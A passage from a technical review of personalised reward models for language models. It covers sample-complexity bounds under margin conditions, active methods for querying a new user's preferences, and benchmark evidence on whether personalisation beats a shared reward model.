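In the offline setting, the developer collects n slates from the reference policy, records who chose what, and fits the model once by maximum likelihood. Kang proves that, whichever truth in the class is the real one,

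P(regret ≥ ε₀) ≤ 2N exp(−cn), with c = γ² / [128 (log K + 2B)²].

Here K is the slate size, and N is the number of reward functions needed to come within γ/32 of every candidate.

Let b be the largest difference between average loss on the data and expected loss for any candidate in the class. The fitted candidate has the lowest loss on the data, so its expected loss can exceed the truth's by at most 2b. The expected loss of any candidate with regret of ε₀ or more exceeds the truth's by at least γ. Training can therefore select such a candidate only if b is at least γ/2, and the probability that b is this large shrinks exponentially with n.

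Now set ε₀ to the floor. Any positive regret is at least that large, so the bound covers every mistake the selector could make. Since no single mistake costs more than 2B, expected regret is at most 4BN exp(−cn), and it falls below a target ε once

n ≥ (1/c) log(4BN/ε).

The required sample size grows as log(1/ε), so each tenfold reduction in the target ε adds the same number of comparisons, whereas a 1/ε rate would multiply the total by ten. With high probability, the selector makes no mistakes except on a set of cases with probability zero. The theorem does not assume that users differ from one another.

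The constants are much less encouraging than the rate. Take pairs, rewards within ±2 and a loss gap of 0.1. Then log K + 2B is 4.69, its square is 22, and

c = 0.01 / (128 × 22) ≈ 0.0000035.

With only two candidates in the class, the bound on the probability of a mistake stays above 1, and so is uninformative, until about 390,000 comparisons. It falls to 5% at 1.2 million. As a rough example of a richer class, suppose the model has ten free parameters and each needs 640 values to cover a range of ±2 at the required precision. The class then has N = 640¹⁰ candidates, and the bound is uninformative until 18 million comparisons. After that, each tenfold reduction in expected regret takes another 650,000 comparisons.

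Most of this comes from the proof technique. For the two candidates about Ben, the theorem guarantees the right selector with 95% probability after about 1.3 million comparisons. A direct calculation shows that the chance that the wrong candidate fits n comparisons better than the right one is at most 0.9836ⁿ. This bound falls to 5% at about 180 comparisons, half of them from Ben.

Kang also proves a lower bound. If two candidates have different selectors, no method can get the larger of its two expected regrets below a constant times exp(−κn), where κ is the smaller of the loss gaps between them. The log(1/ε) dependence is therefore the best possible. But the bounds are far apart. For the hardest pair κ equals γ, so with a loss gap of 0.1 the exponent is 0.1 in the lower bound and 0.0000035 in the upper bound, a factor of about 28,000. The theorem shows how regret falls with data, but this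 difference makes it nearly useless for planning how much data to collect.

### A simulation without near-ties

Kang checked the predicted decline with simulated users. Each user had 100 prompts and 100 candidate responses, and the reward model combined ten shared features using weights specific to each user. Kang ran the simulation separately with 10, 50 and 100 users, collecting up to 100,000 pairwise comparisons per run and refitting the model at 100 sample sizes. Each comparison used two responses drawn uniformly from the user's 100. In all three runs, average regret fell roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as expected for an exponential decline. This decline appeared within 100,000 comparisons, far fewer than a bound like the one above would need to guarantee anything.

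The simulation builds in the conditions that most need testing. The simulator enforced a minimum gap of about 0.2, against a median of about 0.45, so there were no near-ties. Every candidate response had a 1% chance of appearing in each position, so no best response was rare. The users followed the logit model exactly, and the fitted model had the right form. Kang also scored the selector on the same prompts and responses that supplied the training data, used one problem instance for each number of users, and reported no error bars.

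The simulated users also supplied far more comparisons than real users do. Even with 100 users, each supplied 1,000 on average, while participants in the PRISM experiments supplied 3.84. Each simulated user's reward function has only 25 unknown numbers, because prompts and responses are five-dimensional and the reward is linear in each. A thousand comparisons should be plenty to estimate these without other users' data. The results therefore support the exponential decline, but they are little evidence about how well sharing works when each user supplies little data.

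### Why ordinary models break the second condition

C2 looks like a modest requirement, and Kang calls it a standard margin condition. It rules out more than it seems to.

C1 and C2 conflict when responses can vary continuously, unless Ana's favourite is an isolated point of the support. Under C1, responses close enough to her favourite have almost the same reward, but C2 requires every other supported response to be at least Δ worse. The support therefore can't contain any response that close to her favourite. For example, if the reference policy can produce A, it must be unable to produce a slightly longer version of A.

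In the paper on greedy methods, Kang replies that a language model's responses are discrete sequences of tokens, so C2 should be read as a separation between candidate responses. This removes the mathematical difficulty but leaves a practical one. A good answer usually has near-copies that differ by a comma or a synonym, and a model that can produce the answer can normally produce them too. Ana may value them all equally, in which case her best response isn't unique.

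The second problem concerns the truths. Suppose Ana's weights could lie anywhere on the line from (2, 0) to (0, 2).

| Ana's weights | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C | Best response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1.4 | A | 0.6 |
| (1.4, 0.6) | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 | A and C tie | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | C | 0.4 |
| (0.6, 1.4) | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | B and C tie | 0 |
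| (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 1.4 | B | 0.6 |

As the weights move along the line, the best response changes from A to C to B. It can only change where two responses tie, and C2 forbids ties, so this class breaks C2. By the half-gap rule, small movements within a class that satisfies C2 never change the selector. Any connected class, meaning one that isn't split into separate pieces, therefore either breaks C2 or contains a single selector, in which case there is nothing to learn from users' choices.

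The classes that people fit are connected, since weights and neural network parameters usually range over a ball or a box. To satisfy C2, the analyst would have to cut out every truth with a near-tie, which standard training software does not do. In the example, a minimum gap of 0.2 removes all points where Ana's second weight is between 0.4 and 0.8 or between 1.2 and 1.6, which is 40% of the line. The remaining pieces have A, C and B as their best responses. Every further prompt and user removes more, because a truth stays in the class only if it meets the minimum gap in almost every case.

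### Are near-ties harmless?

Kang defends C2 by arguing that people can't reliably perceive very small differences in quality. The paper on personalised alignment cites low agreement among annotators and calls it natural to treat imperceptible differences as zero. The paper on greedy methods describes the minimum gap as a behaviourally meaningful difference.

The defence is right that when two responses are nearly tied, returning the wrong one makes almost no difference to the user. But C2 assumes that near ties never occur, which is different from treating nearly tied responses as equal. Treating them as equal isn't straightforward either, because small differences add up. Ana may not notice one extra word in a response, but she would notice a hundred, so we can't sort responses into groups where she notices every difference between groups and none within them.

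It would be simpler to choose a tolerance ε₀ and count only regret above it, which requires no minimum gap. Regret in any one case is at most twice the largest reward error. If a sequence of candidates had loss gaps shrinking to zero, then by C1 and the recovery result their reward errors would also shrink to zero, and so would their regret. So for any fixed tolerance there is still a positive γ, and the exponential bound on P(regret ≥ ε₀) still holds. Without C2, however, positive regret can be arbitrarily small. A smaller tolerance can mean a smaller γ, so the log(1/ε) sample size no longer follows.

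How fast regret then falls depends on how common near-ties are. Researchers have studied this for contextual bandits, in which a learner sees a situation, takes an action and observes its reward. The usual margin condition is

P(0 < gap ≤ t) ≤ M t^α for every t > 0,

where M is a constant. *Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2019) states it for two actions. When α is small, near-ties can be common and tiny errors can lead to wrong decisions. When α is large, near-ties are rare. Any distribution of gaps satisfies the condition with α = 0, as *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) points out. The condition leaves out exact ties, which cost nothing, whereas C2 forbids them.

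Suppose C's two scores are equal on each prompt and spread evenly between 0.4 and 1.6 across prompts. Ana's reward for A is always 2, and her reward for C ranges from 0.8 to 3.2. Her gap is at most 0.12 for 10% of prompts and at most 0.06 for 5%, so α is 1. If a model underestimates A's advantage over C by 0.3 on every prompt, it chooses wrongly only where A's true advantage is between 0 and 0.3, and its average regret is about 0.019. Halving the error halves both the number of wrong choices and the average reward lost in each, so average regret falls to a quarter.

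Estimation errors typically shrink like 1/√n, so regret in this example shrinks like 1/n. In *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021) prove the general version for learning from a fixed log of decisions. If the error at each point is of order 1/√n, with only a small chance of being much larger, regret is of order n^(−(1+α)/2).

| Frequency of near-ties | Regret shrinks like | Data needed to reduce regret tenfold |
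|---|---|---|
| No restriction (α = 0) | 1/√n | 100 times as much |
| α = 1 | 1/n | 10 times as much |
| α = 2 | 1/n^1.5 | 4.6 times as much |
| None below a minimum gap (α = ∞) | exp(−cn) | A fixed extra amount |

Hu and colleagues argue that α = 1 should generally hold when situations vary continuously, and prove it for rewards that are linear in features with a bounded density. Problems with finitely many situations typically have a minimum gap, though it may be very small. In their simulation with six features and 64 to 512 observations, regret fell in proportion to n^(−0.96), close to the predicted 1/n.

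The result assumes a fixed, finite set of actions and a numerical reward for each decision, so it doesn't automatically carry over to choices among texts. It would apply most directly to a new user whose weights are the only unknowns and who chooses from a short list of drafts. For such a user, with prompts as varied as real ones, a 1/n decline is more plausible than an exponential one.

Other work on bandits relaxes different assumptions. The proof in *Leveraging Good Representations in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) allows arbitrarily small gaps. It bounds the regret from decisions with gaps above a cut-off and uses the margin condition for the rest. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) obtains fast rates without assuming that the true reward function is in the learner's class. Regret then compares the learner with the best policy in its class, which may not be the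 best for the user.

### Best responses that rarely or never appear

If the reference policy can't produce A, Ana loses 0.6 on top of any regret, and more comparisons don't reduce that loss. Although Ana is worse off without A, the guarantee becomes easier to satisfy, because the gap is now C's 1.4 lead over B, more than double A's 0.6 lead over C.

In practice, a response being rare matters more than it being strictly outside the support, because a language model that samples from its full distribution gives almost every text some positive probability. Suppose the reference policy produces A with probability 0.001 and otherwise produces B or C equally often. A and C then appear together in about one in 1,000 slates, so it takes about 30,000 slates to collect the 30 comparisons that would settle whether Ana prefers A or C.

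The loss gap shrinks accordingly. Kang shows that it is at most K/2 times the mean squared difference between the two reward functions, averaged over the reference policy's responses. If a candidate is right about everything except Ana's reward for A, which it puts at 1 instead of 2, its selector returns C. But with pairs its loss gap is at most 0.001, the probability of A. The exponent in the theorem depends on the square of the loss gap γ, so it is at least 10,000 times smaller than it would be with a gap of 0.1.

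Shared features can help, because Ana's choices on other prompts also give information about her reward for A. But the feature network has to score A correctly, and it may have been trained on few responses like A.

Even with perfect knowledge of Ana's rewards, A is hard to produce. The selector in the theory searches the whole support, but a real system draws a limited number of drafts and returns the best. A set of 16 drafts includes A 1.6% of the time, and a 95% chance of including it requires about 3,000 drafts. Steering the policy with β = 0.5 raises A's probability only from 0.1% to 0.6%, and raising it to about half requires a β of about 0.1.

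Rare responses can also cause mistakes when they are bad. The half-gap rule requires small errors for every response, including those with almost no data. Suppose B is the rare response, A and C are equally common, and the model puts Ana's reward for B at 3 instead of 0. The mean squared error is only 0.009, but the selector always returns B, and Ana loses 2 units of reward. A policy steered by the same estimates with β = 0.5 returns B about 1% of the time. The KL penalty limits how often the policy returns rare responses, whether the model has overrated them or they really are the user's favourites.

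A developer who suspects that good responses are rare can collect slates from a broader source. The offline theorem then applies with that source as the reference policy. If one response in ten came from a second model that produced A, B and C equally often, A's share would rise from 0.1% to 3.4%. The 30 comparisons of A with C would then take about 900 slates instead of 30,000.

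## Which questions should a new user be asked, and how many?

Once a model has learned its shared features, it has only a few unknown weights to estimate for each new user. In active preference learning, the system chooses which responses to show that user instead of waiting for random slates to give enough coverage. The right questions depend on whether the system needs to learn the user's weights or only find the response they would like best.

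### One step with Ana

Suppose Ana is new, and her two weights are equally likely to point in any direction. Suppose also, for now, that she always picks the response with the higher reward. The table shows which directions are still possible after her answers.

| Ana's answers so far | Directions left | A is best | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| A over B | 50% | 88% | 0% | 12% |
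| A over C | 50% | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| C over A | 50% | 0% | 76% | 24% |
| A over B, then A over C | 44% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A over B, then brief and formal over long and informal | 25% | 76% | 0% | 24% |

Either first question halves the possible directions, but asking her to compare A with B is slightly better for finding the best response. The leading candidate then has an 88% chance of being the best whichever way she answers, compared with an average of 82% after she compares A with C.

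The two goals call for different second questions. Suppose Ana has picked A over B. If she then picks A over C, her answer rules out only an eighth of the remaining directions, but it settles which response to give her. Asking her to compare a brief, formal response with a long, informal one rules out half the remaining directions. But if she picks the brief, formal one, her best response is less certain than it was before, because C has become a stronger candidate. A system meant to learn her weights should ask for this comparison, while one that only has to choose among A, B and C should ask her to compare A and C.

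Soare, Lazaric and Munos (2014), in *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, worked out the general version for a learner that observes noisy rewards directly. The weights that make a given response best form a cone, and the learner can stop once every plausible set of weights lies in the same cone. The number of observations it needs is roughly proportional to the largest value, over all rivals a, of

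(variance of the estimated difference between the best response and a) / Δ(a)²,

where Δ(a) is the true difference in reward. The variance depends on which options the learner observes, and the best plan makes this largest value as small as possible. C trails A by 0.6 and B trails A by 2, so the learner must estimate the difference between A and C with about 11 times less variance. A standard alternative, the G-optimal design, minimises the largest variance of any predicted reward and ignores the gaps.

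A third goal is to get the order of every pair right. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, propose asking about the pair whose confidence interval for the reward difference would have to shrink most before it excluded zero. A pair whose interval lies entirely above zero needs no more questions, even if the interval is wide, because the order is already clear. In their example, d unrelated pairs all have a reward difference of 1, except one with a small difference ε. Reducing uncertainty evenly takes on the order of d/ε² answers, while their rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². For six pairs and ε = 0.1, these are 600 and 106, ignoring constants and logarithms.

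Most of those 106 answers go to the pair that matters least to the user. Zhao and Jun want the full order because a reward model should capture more than the winner, which is reasonable when the model will be used to train a policy. When a user is waiting for one good response, it makes more sense to set a tolerance and stop asking once no other response could beat the current best by more than that.

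In the bounds that Soare and colleagues use, choosing questions based on earlier answers also widens the confidence interval by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of features. One of Zhao and Jun's two algorithms avoids this by asking all its selected questions again at the end and fitting the reward function to the second set of answers. Paid labellers might tolerate the repetition, but a new user probably wouldn't.

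### PReF: learn the weights

Shenfeld and colleagues want the weights themselves. This suits a user who will go on to type many prompts, since nobody knows in advance which responses will compete. With the features fixed, PReF repeats four steps:

1. Draw a prompt.
2. Add up what earlier answers have revealed, in the matrix H = Σ p(1 − p) zzᵀ + ρI. Here z is the difference in features between the two responses in an earlier pair, p is the predicted probability of picking the first, and ρ is the strength of the penalty on large weights.
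3. Show the pair with the largest √(zᵀH⁻¹z), which measures how uncertain the model is about the difference in reward.
4. Refit the weights to all the answers.

The third step is simple if the system can generate responses with specified features. The most uncertain direction is the eigenvector of H⁻¹ with the largest eigenvalue, and PReF tries to generate one response with half this vector as its features and another with minus half. After Ana has compared A with B, the most uncertain direction is the one in which brevity and formality rise together, so PReF would ask her to compare a brief, formal response with a long, informal one, as in the last row of the table.

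PReF has no stopping rule, so the developer fixes the number of questions. In simulation, it predicted users' choices as well after 15 questions chosen this way as after more than 40 random ones. Most of the benefit comes from the first few answers. With simulated users who each had two stylistic preferences, the personalised responses beat the original model's 77% of the time after 5 answers, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20.

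Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers. After answering 15 questions each, the volunteers preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's default in 67% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). No volunteers answered randomly chosen questions, so the result does not show how much the choice of questions contributed.

### UserAlign: find one response

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents UserAlign, which looks only for the user's best response to one prompt. It assumes that a user's answers are consistent and free of noise, so one answer rules out all weights that disagree with it. Pădurean and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that people usually have clear and stable preferences during short sessions on a specific task.

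The algorithm first generates a pool of candidates, 20 texts or 40 images in the main experiments. Half are ordinary samples, and for the rest the model first thinks of different interests a user might have. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Fit the user's weights by maximum likelihood, with their length capped at S = 3.
2. List the weights that are still plausible. They must agree with every answer so far, and their loss must be within a set margin of the best fit's.
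3. Take the response that the fitted weights rank first as the current favourite.
4. Find the rival that could beat the favourite by most under any plausible weights, and call that advantage B.
5. Return the favourite if B is at most ε. Otherwise, ask the user to choose between the favourite and the rival.

The tolerance ε is therefore the largest loss of reward that the system will risk by stopping its questions. If the rival has an advantage of 0.5 in reward, a user who follows the logit model would pick it 62% of the time.

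Suppose the algorithm starts with A as Ana's favourite. B could be better by as much as 4.2, so the algorithm asks her to choose between A and B. If she picks A, the largest remaining possible advantage is C's, at 0.85. With ε = 1, the algorithm stops and returns A after one question. With ε = 0.5, it asks about A and C, and if she picks A again, no alternative could be better.

Pădurean and colleagues prove a guarantee for noisy answers, but for a different version of the method, which drops the requirement that the weights agree with every answer and uses only the margin on the loss. If the user follows the logit model, this version returns a response within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The margin is so wide that the method learns very slowly. With Ana's two features and δ = 0.05, 15 answers could not rule out any weights.

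In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini simulated users based on short written personas. The win-rate is the share of comparisons in which the simulated user preferred the final response to the model's default.

| Task | Random response from the pool | UserAlign, ε = 0.5 | UserAlign, ε = 0 | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, 20 texts | 54.0% | 100% after 11.4 questions | 98.7% after 19.1 | 90.0% after 20 |
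| Travel, 20 texts | 58.7% | 94.7% after 11.6 | 100% after 20.7 | 85.3% after 20 |
| Existing benchmark, 20 texts | 51.7% | 84.8% after 5.0 | 96.3% after 21.1 | 81.6% after 20 |
| Game characters, 40 images | 40.7% | 86.0% after 34.1 | 94.7% after 49.3 | 84.0% after 50 |

The version with the guarantee reached between 59% and 85% on these tasks after 199 questions, which was the limit.

With zero tolerance, UserAlign needs about as many comparisons as a simple method that uses no features or statistics. If a user's answers are consistent and free of noise, they can find the best of 20 responses in 19 comparisons by keeping the winner each time and comparing it with the next response. Each text has 64 features, so with only 20 texts, some set of weights will almost always favour any response the user hasn't yet seen, and UserAlign can't rule that response out without asking about it.

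UserAlign saves questions when it accepts a small tolerance or searches a large pool of responses. With 1,000 food suggestions, it reached a win rate of 96.7% after 20 questions, versus 82.7% for random questions. Even a perfect method would need at least five yes–no answers to identify one response among 20, and at least ten among 1,000.

The simulated users also suited the method's assumption, because GPT-4o-mini ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from its answers. The test with people is therefore more informative. Pădurean and colleagues recruited 960 participants, some of whom played a persona while the others followed their own preferences. The table gives win-rates for the second group.

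| Task and number of questions | UserAlign | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Food, 5 | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| Food, 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| Images, 10 | 79.8% | 78.3% |
| Images, 20 | 82.4% | 79.2% |

UserAlign is ahead in every comparison, but each figure has a standard error of three to four percentage points, so the differences for images could easily be due to chance. The study fixed the number of questions, so it did not test the stopping rule on people.

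With UserAlign, the user also has to answer a new set of questions for every prompt. Ten questions may be worth answering for an image that someone will use for months, but hardly for a dinner suggestion. The answers to PReF's 10 to 20 questions are reused for all of a user's later prompts.

### Starting from earlier users

Neither PReF nor UserAlign makes much use of what earlier users' weights suggest about a new user. If an analyst knows that the population is half Anas and half Bens, one answer about A and B gives 0.47 bits of information about the new user's type, and one about A and C gives 0.15. These figures are the mutual information between the answer and the type, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the type. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) uses a similar measure to pick the pairs of screen designs that best reveal which earlier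 users a newcomer resembles.

In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) ask users about criteria directly, such as how much they want a conversational tone. Their system, CAPE, uses complete profiles of earlier users to learn which preferences tend to occur together. A new user who rejects a conversational tone probably wants formal definitions, so CAPE asks about those next. The list has 15 criteria, of which a typical user cares about only two to four, and CAPE asks five questions.

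On four sets of problems with simulated users, CAPE asked five questions and reached 77% to 87% of the improvement that full knowledge of the user's preferences would bring. Assuming that every user had the population's average preferences reached 72% to 82% without any questions, so the five questions added four to six percentage points. Choosing the questions adaptively saved about one question compared with choosing them at random. The learned links between criteria mattered far more than adaptive choice.

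Questions also have a drawback if users have to read poor responses while the system learns. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, measure this by adding up the regret of both responses in every pair. For Ana, a choice between A and B is the better opening question, but it adds 2 to the total regret. A choice between A and C adds 0.6, the least possible as long as the system has to show her two different responses.

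The CODuel method uses earlier users' sessions to learn how tastes vary, and starts each new user from that distribution. In a test, simulated students each asked a tutor 24 questions and, for each question, saw answers in two of six teaching styles. CODuel removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable regret that random pairs would cause, a little over half of what the best fixed weights for each student, chosen with hindsight, would have removed.

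### Pairs, larger slates and ratings

A user can answer in ways other than choosing between two responses. The table compares the formats by what the user must read and the most one answer could reveal.

| Format | Responses to read | Most information per answer | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | 2 | 1 bit | Separating close rivals |
| Pick from three | 3 | 1.6 bits | Short lists |
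| Pick from 20 | 20 | 4.3 bits | Responses that take seconds to judge |
| Thumbs up or down | 1 | 1 bit | Sorting a long list roughly |
| Rate one criterion from 1 to 5, or "no preference" | 0 | 2.6 bits | Criteria the user can put into words |

Pairs and picks from three again yield about the same per response read. Large slates yield less, and Pădurean and colleagues argue that picking one winner from a large pool becomes impractical, though they did not test this. A user who answers 11 of UserAlign's questions may well read a dozen different responses, so reading all 20 once and picking a favourite isn't obviously more work. In the study with people, a session took 7.5 minutes on average, or roughly 25 seconds per comparison, including the instructions.

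Much of what ratings reveal may be irrelevant, even though they look best by this count. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, study when to use thumbs-up ratings and when to use comparisons. They treat a rating as a comparison between the item and a fixed threshold. Ratings therefore carry information about the items' average quality, which doesn't help to choose among them. This average is the constant that a user's choices can't reveal, and a method that rewards any reduction in uncertainty will use too many ratings to learn it.

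Suppose Ana gives a thumbs up more often than not when a response's reward is above 1, and her ratings follow the same logit rule as her choices. One comparison of A with C then measures their difference in reward as precisely as 2.1 ratings of each. But 20 ratings are enough for a first impression of 20 responses, which form 190 possible pairs, most of them including a response that will never win.

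Goldberger and Rudi therefore use more ratings at first, to find the good items, and more comparisons later, to rank them. At each step, their algorithm picks the evaluation that gives the largest reduction, per unit of cost, in the expected loss from misplaced items. Ratings and comparisons can differ in both cost and accuracy. Their setting has many evaluators who judge the same underlying quality, so the method doesn't learn one person's weights. Starting with ratings and moving to comparisons should still work for a single user, though, and the ratings would be easier to interpret, since a thumbs up can mean different things to different people.

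They also point out a flaw in the rule of asking only what could change the current choice. When one candidate is well ahead, no single yes–no answer can change the choice, so the rule gives every question a value of zero, even though several answers together might change it.

### When answers conflict or features are missing

Under the logit model, Ana picks A over B 88% of the time but A over C only 65% of the time. If a system asks her one question about each pair of remaining candidates and treats her answers as certain, it returns A 57% of the time, C 41% and B 2%.

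UserAlign is vulnerable to this problem because its questions tend to get harder as it approaches the best response. It drops the weak candidates first, so the last few comparisons are between responses the user likes almost equally, and these are the answers most likely to be wrong. Such errors do little harm to the choice of response when the two really are close, but a wrong answer also makes the algorithm permanently rule out the true weights.

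Most errors don't produce a visible conflict either. If Ana picks X over Y and then mistakenly picks Z over X, both answers fit a user who likes brevity and formality about equally. The algorithm can't detect the mistake from these answers, and it avoids repeating pairs, which could reveal it. When no weights fit all the answers, the algorithm's assumption must be false, but Pădurean and colleagues keep only the best-fitting weights. No rival can beat the favourite under those weights, so B falls to zero and the algorithm stops asking questions.

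The logit model handles random errors better but needs more questions, and it assumes that a large difference in reward always makes a choice easier. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue that people give unreliable answers both when two items are nearly identical and when they are completely different. The second case poses a difficulty for PReF, which selects pairs that differ strongly in the direction where its estimate is least certain. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robotics paper, instead models how much each feature influences a person's answer to each question, and selects questions accordingly.

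Missing features cause a different kind of failure. Suppose the model's only features are brevity and formality, Ana also likes humour, and C is funny enough to be her favourite. She will pick C over A, and a system that only has to choose among these three responses will correctly return C. But the model will fit her pick with a positive weight on formality, so on her next prompt it will recommend a fairly formal response with no jokes.

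More questions don't make up for a missing feature. The confidence region in PReF and the guarantee for UserAlign both assume that some set of weights on the given features describes the user exactly. If none does, more answers narrow the estimate around the wrong weights. Ana will also never be shown two responses that differ only in humour, because their features are identical and so are their predicted rewards. UserAlign's 64 general-purpose text features can fit almost any preference among 20 responses, so they are less likely to miss something within one pool. PReF's six or so learned features are more likely to miss something, especially if the training users did not care about humour.

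A developer can check for both problems by setting aside a few questions. Repeating an earlier pair shows how consistent the user is. Asking about a few random pairs, and leaving those answers out of the fitting, shows whether the learned weights predict this user's choices better than the population's average weights do. If the user answers only 10 or 15 questions, two or three checks leave noticeably fewer for learning the weights, and they can reveal only large failures for any one user. Pooled over many users, the same checks would show whether the features are missing something that people care about.

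## Do learned user rewards lead to better responses in practice?

Researchers can test a personalised reward model by checking whether it predicts which of two existing responses a user will pick, or whether users prefer the responses it helps to produce. They mostly report the first test, since it needs only some comparisons held back from training. The second usually requires asking the users to judge new responses. Kang calls the evidence so far mixed, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in the users, the data and the test.

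### Real people and simulated users

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) is still the most widely used collection of choices by real people. It links every rating to a pseudonymous identifier, so researchers can fit a reward function to each participant. Participants began each conversation by typing a prompt and rating responses from up to four language models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, and the participant rated two more responses at each later turn.

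Researchers have to turn these ratings into comparisons, and how many they get depends on the method they use. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports 22.1 comparisons per training user, compared with 3.84 in the LoRe experiments.

Simulating users costs less than recruiting real ones. *PersonalLLM* (2024) creates simulated users from ten existing reward models by giving each user a random set of weights and adding up the weighted scores. *PAFO* (2026) uses 100 such users with 20 samples each. These users fit the factor model by design, with the ten reward models as shared features. A method that does well on them has recovered a structure built into the simulation, which is weak evidence that people's tastes have the same structure.

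Two newer benchmarks build comparisons without asking anyone to choose. Pref-LaMP, from Rezk and colleagues, assumes that researchers prefer their own paper's title to that of a similar paper. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write one response that meets a user's criteria and another that avoids them. By contrast, for *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) recruited 530 of the PRISM participants again two years later. They also describe Community Alignment, a larger collection of real choices.

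| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Users | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Real people's ratings | 1,500 | About 46 rated responses each |
| PersonalLLM | Weighted mixtures of ten reward models | Unlimited | 20 samples each in *PAFO* |
| Pref-LaMP | Authors' own titles | 611 | About 49 comparisons each |
| Personalized RewardBench | Criteria attached to each user's question | 2,830 | 1 comparison each |
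| Community Alignment | Real people | Representative samples from five countries | 233,000 comparisons in total |
| PRISM-X | Returning PRISM participants | 530 | About 128 judgements each |

### Gains in predicting choices

Predicting new choices by people in the training data is easier than predicting choices by new people, and Barreto and colleagues treat the two as separate goals.

For people in the training data, the gain depends heavily on the dataset. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. In the first, P-SOUPS, simulated users hold opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, so at least one user disagrees with the others on every pair. In the second, eight of PersonalLLM's reward models serve as users and disagree on 87% of pairs. In the third, five real labellers compare summaries of Reddit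 posts and disagree on 49% of pairs.

When users disagreed strongly, the methods' accuracy differed by up to 36%. On the Reddit summaries, all but one method did about equally well, which is unsurprising because the majority's choice matched each labeller's own 81% to 87% of the time. The best method overall trains one model on everyone's data and learns a code for each user, as Li and colleagues had proposed. It beat training a separate reward model for each user by up to 6%.

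Average results can hide which users benefit. One of the eight PersonalLLM users agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. A shared reward model did not work for this user, a separate model did, and the method with the best average accuracy worked only partly.

Results for new users are more mixed. Dong and colleagues used simulated users to test group preference optimisation (GPO), which trains a model to infer tastes from a few examples. They found that GPO needed only 30 to 300 comparisons to approach the accuracy of individual models trained on full data. Copying the reward model of the most similar existing user hardly improved on the shared model.

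Rezk and colleagues then tested six personalised methods on new users in three datasets. The table gives the share of held-out comparisons that each reward model ordered correctly.

| Data | Best personalised method | Other personalised methods | Shared reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 31 new users | 87.0% (PAL) | 65.3% to 82.6% | 73.7% |
| PRISM, 139 new users | 62.7% (PReF) | 49.1% to 62.5% | 64.5% |
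| Pref-LaMP, 126 new users | 85.0% (a variant of LoRe) | 43.6% to 67.3% | 85.0% |

Personalisation clearly helped on the Reddit summaries, where each new user had 100 comparisons and Rezk and colleagues describe the preferences as simple and binary. On PRISM, no personalised method beat the shared model. The main text of their paper gives higher PRISM figures than the table, 77.9% for the shared model and 74.3% for PReF, but these use only one test comparison per user. With 139 comparisons in total, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the table's results on the full test set are more reliable.

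Rezk and colleagues did not replicate either method exactly. They left out the reward model that LoRe normally starts from, which has already learned from a large set of comparisons, and they altered PReF so that it could score one response at a time. But they also have reason to doubt the original PRISM results. They report that LoRe's released code does not reproduce its PRISM results because of a fault in preparing the data. PReF's own PRISM experiments relied on simulated judgements, so they provide little evidence about how the method copes with real people's sparse choices.

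A model can score well on a personalisation benchmark without personalising. On Personalized RewardBench, the best model, Gemini-3-Flash, ordered up to 75.9% of pairs correctly without any information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between users' criteria and what people generally like. General quality is a further clue, because their human raters scored the rejected responses 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale, although the paper says that the two responses in each pair differ only in how well they meet the user's criteria.

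### How a more accurate model can choose worse

Suppose Ana prefers response A to response C, but a model ranks C just above A. The model orders two of her three pairs of responses correctly and still returns the wrong response. Another model could also order two pairs correctly but return the right response, because its only mistake is the order of the two responses she likes less.

| Estimated rewards for A, B, C | Pairs in the right order | Ana's picks predicted | Response returned | Regret |
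|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1.4 (the truth) | 3 of 3 | 78% | A | 0 |
| 1.3, 0, 1.4 | 2 of 3 | 68% | C | 0.6 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.2 | 2 of 3 | 57% | A | 0 |

A benchmark measures the third column, because the test data contain Ana's actual picks, including the ones that go against her rewards. On this measure, the second model scores 11 percentage points higher than the third model, although only the third model gives Ana her best response.

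This happens because the two models make different mistakes. The third model puts B above C. Ana picks C over B 80% of the time, so this mistake lowers accuracy a lot, but it adds no regret because neither response is her favourite. The second model puts C above A. Ana picks A over C only 65% of the time, so this mistake lowers accuracy less, but it changes which response she receives.

In a larger set of responses, most comparisons don't involve the user's favourite. Sixteen drafts form 120 pairs, and a model that swaps only the top two gets 119 of them right but still picks the wrong favourite. If the test pairs include many responses that nearly everyone dislikes, a shared reward model will also score well, and accuracy will hardly reflect differences between users.

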